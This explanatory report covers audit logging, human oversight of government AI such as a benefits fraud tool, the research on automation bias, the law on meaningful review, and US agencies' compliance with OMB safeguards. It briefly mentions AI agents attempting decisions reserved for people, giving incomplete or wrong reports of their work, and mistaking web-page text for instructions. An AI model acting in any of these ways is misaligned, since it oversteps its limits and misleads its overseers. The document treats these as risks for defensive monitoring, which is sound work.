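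If the agent had worked through caseworker 112's account, the log would show all five steps as the caseworker's. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the system's accountable owner and to the person it is working for. The log should also record when one agent starts another. Otherwise, an auditor could trace an action to a program without finding out who started it.

The agency should give the agent only the permissions its task requires and record which ones it had at the time. It should also log refused actions. Step 4 did no harm, but the overseer would want to know that the agent had tried to make a decision reserved for a person.

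The claims database and the other systems the agent uses should write these records, because an agent's own report of its work may be incomplete or wrong. The agent should not be able to change the records. The log should also include a copy of any web page the agent read, because the page may change by the next day or may have contained text that the agent mistook for an instruction.

Long tasks are much harder to repeat exactly. If each step independently had a 98% chance of matching the original, a 20-step run would match in full 67% of the time and a 100-step run only 13% of the time. An agency that uses AI agents therefore has to rely even more on the records it stored.

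### Privacy and cost

A complete log also holds detailed information about the people behind 40,000 claims a month, nearly all of whom are honest. The US Privacy Act generally limits agencies to personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work. It also requires the records they use in decisions about people to be complete enough to be fair to them. An agency can meet both requirements by keeping full records of the 2,000 flagged claims and short ones for the rest, restricting who may read them and logging each time someone does. It should delete all these records after the last possible appeal or the legally required retention period, whichever ends later.

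Deleting personal data would break a hash chain that contained it. The agency can instead store the data separately and put only its hash in the chain, which then stays intact after the data is deleted. Somebody could still guess a simple entry, such as a score between 0 and 100, by hashing every possible value. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete the number along with the data.

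The log is also a way to monitor staff. If managers used the opening and closing times to push for faster checks, caseworkers might leave claims open to look thorough, and the times would lose their value as evidence.

Storage is cheap compared with staff time. If a full record takes 2 megabytes and a short one 5 kilobytes, the fraud tool's log grows by about 50 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a memory stick. If caseworkers spend one minute writing the reason for each decision on the 2,000 claims flagged each month, they add 33 hours to the 500 that the checks already take. If agents took 100 steps on each of those claims, they would produce 200,000 records a month, far more than anyone could read, so the overseer would need automatic alerts for refused actions and a random sample of the rest.

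The agency can check whether its log is good enough without waiting for an appeal. Every quarter, someone from outside the claims division could pick ten decisions at random and try to reconstruct them from the records alone. At three hours each, this would take 30 hours, and the reviewer would notice by summer if any field had been missing in May.

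## Can the assigned people catch the system's errors?

The log for claim 48213 shows that the caseworker stopped the payment after six minutes, without opening the payroll data. Governments rely on caseworkers like this one to catch a system's mistakes before those mistakes harm anyone. Experiments suggest that people catch some mistakes, mostly when they have other information and know how to use it, but that they also accept a lot of wrong advice and sometimes overrule correct advice. An agency can't assume that its reviewers will catch errors, but it can test whether they do.

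### Green's argument

The best-known case against relying on human oversight comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The argument has four steps:

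1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People usually can't do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore reassures officials and the public without removing the risk, and agencies adopt tools that they should have fixed or rejected.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

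Most of the evidence concerns the second step. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often err in the other direction by overruling a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

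Green also gives a reason to expect this. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than the job they had before.

Green's third step uses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court's reassurance that the sentence would have been the same no longer holds.

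The third step is weaker where oversight is only one of several safeguards. OMB and the EU AI Act also require testing and an assessment of a system's effects, so human review isn't the public's only protection from a bad tool. But neither requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors before it counts them as a safeguard.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers can't justify using a tool that an agency should not use at all. A caseworker who checked every Robodebt calculation for arithmetic mistakes would have left the unlawful debts in place.

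### The moral crumple zone

The person in Green's fourth step is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame to protect the organisation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's 2019 article draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the controls and automation had made those errors more likely.

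Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

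Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly. But blaming only the officers lets the department discipline a detective and keep a tool that is just as likely to produce another false match. Similarly, the caseworker on claim 48213 made a mistake, but someone else decided to put an untested summary on the screen and to allow a few minutes for each check.

### Child welfare workers who overruled bad scores

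*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that staff can catch errors in real work. It studies a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scores 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

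A fault in the tool entered zeros for some of a family's past records, so the tool displayed the wrong score for some reports. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed the researchers to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The analysis covered 11,802 reports.

Workers did well when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The findings supported their suspicions, too. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

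The workers did less well when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all the reports it marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They overruled the other 43% of the mistaken markings, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, they treated overrated reports much like correctly scored ones. This is the study's less encouraging result for the benefits agency, because a false fraud flag also overstates risk.

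Another limit is that the study's "right" score is the tool's own prediction from correct data. The study therefore shows that workers resisted a data fault, but not that they could improve on a tool that was working properly. Many of the errors were also small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good results. The workers could still open the original records, which showed the missing history, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. People hired later might not have the same skill. Workers can evidently correct individual cases without realising that the errors share a cause. The researchers think workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

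### Civil servants, recruiters and lenders

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

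In the second experiment, people followed a negative prediction more readily, regardless of its source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested them shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and suspect that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

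The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether professionals correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay, so the researchers could use those results to pay participants more for better choices.

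| Group | Participants | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | None |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | Favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans |

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but its members followed that AI as readily as the other group followed the fair one. People who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

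Yet participants also ignored a lot of useful advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. The conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, therefore describes the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

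The two findings are compatible. Advice that changes only a few choices can still shift the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction, and people who reject advice don't necessarily reject the bad parts. Interviews with 13 participants suggest another problem. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment had low stakes, since each participant earned only about five euros and nobody lost a real job or loan.

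### Doctors working with language models

Most of the careful experiments on language models and professional judgment involve doctors, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of them. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors with access left much of its good advice unused.

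Later trials found larger benefits. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved treatment decisions, though doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Doctor and model together did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

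These results show that a good model can help, but oversight depends on what people do when the model is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and the doctors had more AI training than most caseworkers will get.

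Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians diagnoses from a conventional image-reading model. When the researchers deliberately biased the model, the clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw pictures showing which part of the X-ray the model had used, their accuracy still fell by about nine points.

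In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched their answer to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper counts those 38 as automation bias and puts the rate at about 7%, but that is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

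AI assistance can thus raise average accuracy and also cause new mistakes, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates. The trials by Goh and by Qazi used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. A better model makes fewer errors, but its users have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

### Why the results conflict

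Part of the disagreement comes from different measures of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, while Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice produces worse answers than right advice. A person who believes every adviser, human or machine, would show no automation bias in the first experiment and a great deal in the second.

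Some errors are also easier to see than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for research on oversight, ties the effectiveness of oversight to whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A hotline worker who sees a family's long history on one screen and a low score on another has an obvious reason to doubt the score, while a doctor who reads a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis has to find the flaw in the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

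The kind of task may matter most in whether caseworkers trust a system too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mainly involve diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while studies of algorithm aversion mainly involve forecasts of what people will do, such as whether a student will succeed. Reviewing a flagged claim is closer to diagnosis, because the claim is already fraudulent or not when the caseworker opens it. This suggests that the benefits agency should worry more about caseworkers accepting false flags than rejecting true ones. But 86% of its flags are false, so caseworkers could also learn to dismiss them all, including the 280 real frauds. The agency therefore has to measure how often caseworkers make each kind of error.

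### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that the evidence is mixed but argue that overseers can effectively reduce risk if and only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the people who review the fraud tool's flags.

| Condition | What it means | How the benefits agency could fail |
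|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what happens | The software stops a payment before anyone opens the claim |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to see the risk and what to do about it | Caseworkers see the score but not the payroll data |
| Self-control | The person can stay attentive and carry out a decision | A caseworker reads 48 similar flags a day |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A manager rewards caseworkers for each payment they stop |

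On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. This answers Elish's problem, because a caseworker who couldn't stop the harm, or couldn't have known about it, isn't morally responsible for it, even if their job description includes oversight. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

They also list what helps and hinders people in practice, and they include accountability in both groups. People who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if an agency requires a written report only when someone overrules the system, staff may accept a doubtful flag to avoid the paperwork. The benefits agency should therefore require a reason for every decision, or at least for every stopped payment, since stopping a payment is the decision that hurts the claimant.

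Conflicting roles are another hazard, for instance if the claims director both owns and oversees the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with research on job design. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could improve overseers' intentions, although no interface can prevent someone with bad motives from overseeing badly.

Green could accept all four conditions and reply that agencies seldom meet them. Sterz and colleagues don't estimate how often agencies do, and they deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job. So their account is most useful as a list of things to fix. It doesn't rebut Green's second premise, and anyone who claims that a particular agency's reviewers are effective still needs evidence from that agency.

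### Institutional oversight

Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution in two stages, but doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency justifies in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses are off limits however accurate they become. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

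| | Decision needs little judgment | Decision needs much judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide; algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide; algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

Green's proposal requires an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the system, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body must review and approve the agency's justification. Green's models for this review include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology, and the public comment process for US federal regulations.

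Green's approach would treat two decisions involving the fraud tool differently. Choosing which claims to read first needs little judgment, so the tool could do most of it. Deciding whether a gap in someone's paperwork is innocent needs a lot of judgment, so the approach would require evidence that caseworkers decide better when they see the score. If they don't, the agency could use the score to order the queue and then hide the score from caseworkers.

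Public approval would be slow if it applied to every tool, and councillors may understand a fraud model no better than caseworkers do. Green partly addresses these problems by limiting the requirement to high-stakes uses. Approval by elected officials seems most worthwhile for contested technology such as facial recognition, where people disagree about values as much as accuracy. Canada already asks ministers to approve its highest-impact systems. Requiring agencies to test human review is easier to defend for every tool, because an agency that wants to count it as a safeguard ought to know whether it works.

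### When a human counts in law

European data protection law also distinguishes real from nominal review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, the person consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid these limits by having an employee click "approve".

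The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low.

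If the fraud tool's vendor calculates the scores and the agency stops nearly every payment that the tool flags, the vendor's score could count as the decision in the same way. The ruling is less directly relevant to an agency that runs its own tool, because the score never passes to another organisation. In that case, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the agency's review is genuine. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an agency should check the current text before relying on any of this.

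The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. When an organisation assesses whether there was meaningful involvement, it must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling the person. The Act does not otherwise define the phrase, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

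The consequences also differ from those in the EU. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for disability benefits. Under guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, also quoted by Green, a "rubber-stamped" decision does not count as human. The guidance predates the Act but fits the new wording.

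None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of outputs that people must reject. Some guidance treats constant agreement with the system as a warning sign, although people reviewing a very accurate tool would seldom have reason to disagree. The fraud tool is not that accurate. If caseworkers clear only 200 of the 2,000 flagged claims, they fail to clear at least 1,520 honest claimants, and the agency would struggle to show that its reviews were meaningful.

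### How many reviewers would the fraud tool need?

Suppose leave, training and other duties leave each caseworker 120 hours a month for reviewing flags.

| Time per flag | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 9 |

The benefit of those hours depends on how well the caseworkers review. If they clear 60% of the 1,720 honest claimants, 688 people stay wrongly flagged each month, compared with 1,548 if they clear only 10%. In either case, the agency could truthfully report that a human reviews every flag.

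If the extra 20 minutes per flag raised the share from 10% to 60%, the agency would spend another 667 hours and clear another 860 honest people, about 1.3 per hour. That seems worthwhile when the alternative is a missed rent payment. But more time may not have that effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure abandoned right answers about as often as those without it. A caseworker who spends 30 minutes rereading a misleading summary may learn less than one who spends 10 minutes checking the payroll data.

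The agency could test whether reviewers catch more errors with more time by randomly assigning each flag either ten or thirty minutes of review. It should also compare hiring more reviewers with cheaper changes, such as raising the score that triggers a flag or continuing payments until a review ends.

### From checking outputs to supervising agents

Agencies that can't pay for nine reviewers may look for ways to avoid reviewing every output. Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who in October 2026 called a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, set conditions for the alternative, which is to limit AI agents' permissions and monitor them continuously. Will reports that Rojas would let agents run without a person only where an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones.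 Rojas also said that the necessary thinking was still being developed and that vendors would have to improve how they build AI into their products.

These are mainly security measures and address only some of the ways an agent can fail. Network monitoring can show that an agent has opened files it doesn't need, but not that it has misread a payslip it was supposed to use. Permissions limit the harm from such a mistake if the agency chooses them with the claimant in mind.

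For the benefits agency, that could mean letting an agent clear flags by itself while only a caseworker can stop a payment. Suppose the agent clears 1,200 of the 2,000 flags. In the same 333 hours, caseworkers could then spend 25 minutes on each of the remaining 800, instead of ten minutes on each of the 2,000. The agent's mistakes among the 1,200 would mostly cost the agency money, and would not leave an honest person without income. To estimate how much fraud the agent lets through, caseworkers could reopen 60 of those claims each month, chosen at random, which would take 30 hours at half an hour each.

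The overseer then has to watch the agent as well as the caseworkers, and notice, for instance, if the share of flags the agent clears suddenly falls. This is hard to do well. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. Automatic alerts help, but someone has to decide what triggers them and check that they still work.

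Rojas has a reasonable point about reviewing everything, and his alternative may be enough for low-stakes work. But a staff shortage doesn't justify letting an agent stop someone's benefit without review. A department with too few reviewers can have the tool flag fewer claims.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is for the agency to plant errors in cases where it already knows the right answer. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices.

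The benefits agency could test caseworkers during their normal work by taking 50 old honest claims that the system wrongly flagged, changing the identifying details, and mixing them into a month's queue. It should add some proven frauds so that caseworkers can't pass by clearing everything. Staff should know that tests happen but not which claims are tests, and the software must keep test decisions from affecting real payments. At ten minutes each, the 50 honest claims would take about eight hours to review.

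If caseworkers clear 30 of the 50, their true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. If they clear five, it is probably between 4% and 21%. The test is therefore precise enough to distinguish a good review process from a poor one, but not to rank three caseworkers who each saw about 17 test claims. Using it to punish individuals would also recreate the moral crumple zone.

Override rates are cheaper to collect because the decision log already contains them, but they are easy to misread. Suppose two teams each clear 1,200 of the 2,000 flags:

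| | Honest claims cleared | Frauds cleared by mistake | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that clears flags at random | 1,032 | 168 | 112 |
| Careful team | 1,160 | 40 | 240 |

Both have an override rate of 60%. The rate measures only how often people disagree with the tool, so the agency needs the planted claims, or a second review of a random sample, to learn whether they disagree about the right cases. Override rates are more useful for spotting changes and differences. If the rate fell from 60% to 20% in the month after the vendor added written summaries, that would suggest the summaries are too persuasive. Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals partly follow their own preferences when they reject advice, and recommend mechanisms that let people justify their overrides.

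The agency can also change the order of work. Green and Sterz et al. both cite evidence that people judge better if they reach a preliminary view before they see the algorithm's answer, though people like such systems less. When a queue contains only flagged claims, caseworkers already know the tool's answer. Adding 200 unflagged claims and hiding the scores would make them start from the evidence, but it would take 33 hours a month.

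The results belong in the system's file, because the owner's risk acceptance depends on them. If the claims director signed on the assumption that caseworkers clear 60% of false flags, and the test shows they clear 10%, the director accepted 688 wrongly flagged people a month when the actual number is 1,548. The agency should then suspend the flags or keep payments running while the director decides whether to sign again.

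## Did US agencies meet the April 2026 deadline?

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards that OMB requires for each high-impact use of AI, including human review, or end that use. The Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs reported that they had complied. Other agencies published incomplete records, removed the high-impact label from some systems, or missed the deadline. The public can't tell how many systems met the rules, because the main evidence is an inventory that agencies fill in themselves.

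### What agencies report

Each year, civilian agencies send OMB an inventory of their AI use cases and publish most of it as a spreadsheet. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, they list uses they are developing, piloting or running, or have recently retired. They can report common office uses, such as transcribing meetings, as a group. The exemptions for defence, national security and research in Executive Order 13960 largely apply here too.

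OMB's form has 23 general fields, on matters such as a system's purpose, vendor and data. Deployed high-impact uses have nine more. The benefits agency might fill them in like this for its fraud tool:

| Field | Agency's answer | What a claimant still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Yes | 86% of flagged claimants are honest |
| Impact assessment | Yes | The agency had to revise its first version |
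| Potential impacts | "Some payments may be delayed" | The tool wrongly flags 1,720 people a month |
| Independent review | Yes | The reviewer objected to the first test |
| Monitoring | Yes | How many claims the tool flagged last month |
| Operator training | Yes | Whether caseworkers understand the score |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Whether anyone has tried it |
| Appeal process | Yes | How many appeals succeed |
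| Feedback from users and the public | Consulted caseworkers | Whether claimants had a say |

Seven of the nine fields are multiple choice, and the agency doesn't have to attach its test report or impact assessment. None of the 32 fields covers who owns the system, who oversees it or who signed the risk acceptance. The form includes an email address, but agencies can replace it in the public version with a general address for inquiries. They can also remove each use's reference number, which makes it harder to follow a system from year to year.

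Agencies may withhold an AI use, or some of its details, where the law allows. OMB doesn't accept embarrassment or a wish to hide violations of law as a reason.

An agency can leave the nine safeguard fields blank if it reclassifies a system as a pilot or decides that it isn't high-impact.

### How much AI do agencies report?

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 uses, about half the total, were deployed or in a pilot. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

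Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, also put the yearly growth at 70%, while Government Executive and Global Government Forum put it at 105%. The figures differ because they use different counts for 2024. The 105% figure starts from 1,757 uses, the total on 16 December 2024. That total left out the Departments of Transportation and Education, among others, as BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) noted at the time. By 23 January 2025, late submissions had raised it to 2,133, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The better figure is 69%, which is the growth from this more complete count.

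Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research and development. Excluding NASA, reported uses grew 51%.

### Which agencies were ready?

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and checked their inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed picture in April 2026:

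| Agency | What it reported or published | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Results behind the answers |
| Labor | Full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information | Results behind the answers |
| NASA | Proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | Independent review not done; monitoring unfinished |
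| State | No use decommissioned, though it listed one high-impact pilot as retired | Appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools | Reasons; it didn't reply to FedScoop |
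| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | No updated inventory and no reply | Any evidence of compliance since the last version |

NASA's case shows why the inventory is useful despite its limits. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the guardrails were in place, but NASA's inventory entry showed that nobody had completed the independent review. NASA therefore needed to finish the review, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

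Some reclassifications look reasonable. The Energy Department's two tools were general office assistants at a national laboratory, and an assistant that drafts emails isn't normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But staff could also use these tools to summarise complaints or compare job applicants, so the department should explain which uses it permits.

The one waiver FedScoop described was also from the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, and tools with that label don't need a waiver, so either the label or the waiver seems to be a mistake.

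The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses. The SBA's inspector general has since warned the agency and wants it to classify such uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). EPA has revised its entries since FedScoop's article, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a spreadsheet dated 4 May.

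Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), published on 15 April, reports a worse result overall, with more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacking some of the required information about safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with FedScoop's account of Veterans Affairs. At most 445 uses could be deployed and high-impact, so the department's 90 complete entries would be at least 20% of them, leaving at most 80% incomplete. Brookings may have used an earlier version of the department's entries. It also counted a safeguard as missing if an agency had marked it "in process" for a system already in use, so it may have treated some of the 90 entries as incomplete even though they were filled in.

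*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally by AI Analytics, found a reported appeal process for only 16 of 445 systems. The other 429 don't necessarily violate the rules, because agencies don't have to answer the question for pilots and systems in development. But people affected by these systems will seldom learn from the inventory whether they can appeal.

### The extensions of 2024

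Agencies had already missed the December 2024 deadline that President Biden's rules set for similar safeguards. OMB gave extensions of up to a year for 206 AI uses. Agencies said they had trouble arranging independent evaluations, completing impact assessments and reducing new risks, according to BABL AI.

At that point, agencies had identified 227 uses as affecting rights or safety. In *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, Vota divides the number of extensions by 227 and calls the result a 91% non-compliance rate. This overstates non-compliance, because an extension was a lawful way to get more time and the count of uses was incomplete. By January 2025, agencies had identified 351 such uses. If OMB granted no further extensions, 59% of them had one.

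There were signs before the deadline that agencies might miss it. Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* that only about half of agencies published the compliance plans due in September 2024.

None of the agencies in FedScoop's April 2026 article cited an extension, but that isn't necessarily a sign of progress. A system with an extension stayed on the list of risky uses, and its agency still had to finish the safeguards. If an agency instead decides that a system isn't high-impact, it no longer has to finish them.

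Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept many of these safeguards, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024. Homeland Security had a better excuse than most agencies because it had worked through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that excuse, since officials knew the deadline was coming.

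### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its revised inventory in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, of which it had more than 50 at various stages. It had also changed the status of several systems, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares with the January version:

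| System | Change | What DHS published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | No longer high-impact | No reason; earlier safeguard answers deleted |
| Consular Consolidated Database (immigration services) | No longer high-impact | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (immigration enforcement) | Moved back to a pilot | No reason; safeguard answers, all "in-progress", deleted |
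| Real-Time Language Translation Services (immigration enforcement) | Now listed as deployed, since June 2025 | Vendor, risks and how it reduces them |
| Answer Engine (airport security screening) | Now high-impact | Safeguards described; appeals "not applicable" |
| Hurricane Score (immigration enforcement) | Retired | In use since February 2019 |

The first change is the hardest to defend. DHS gave no reason for it in the inventory, though OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of such decisions. DHS also removed information the public had already seen. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides that a system poses less risk.

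DHS had listed the licence plate tool as operational since September 2025, and a pilot is exempt from the full safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration. The inventory contains no evidence that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) cut back its use of the tool, though the agency may have done so.

Some of the changes are encouraging. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade immigration authorities while their cases were pending, and a tool that scored job applicants' résumés. Retiring a system is a legitimate way to meet the deadline, although DHS hasn't said whether the deadline was the reason. DHS also reclassified one system as high-impact and disclosed the translation tool in useful detail, but only a year after ICE began using it.

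### What counts as a "principal basis"?

Most of the disputed decisions depend on the words "a principal basis" in OMB's definition of high-impact AI. In January, DHS listed 46 active uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and accepted 51 as high-impact. For most of the 46, DHS said the AI supported a decision rather than forming its principal basis, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

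Agencies have a reasonable argument against requiring an impact assessment and an appeal process for every tool that influences a decision. Nearly any software can do that in some way, including a search engine that helps an officer find a file. Applying these requirements to all of it would leave agencies less time to examine the tools that matter most.

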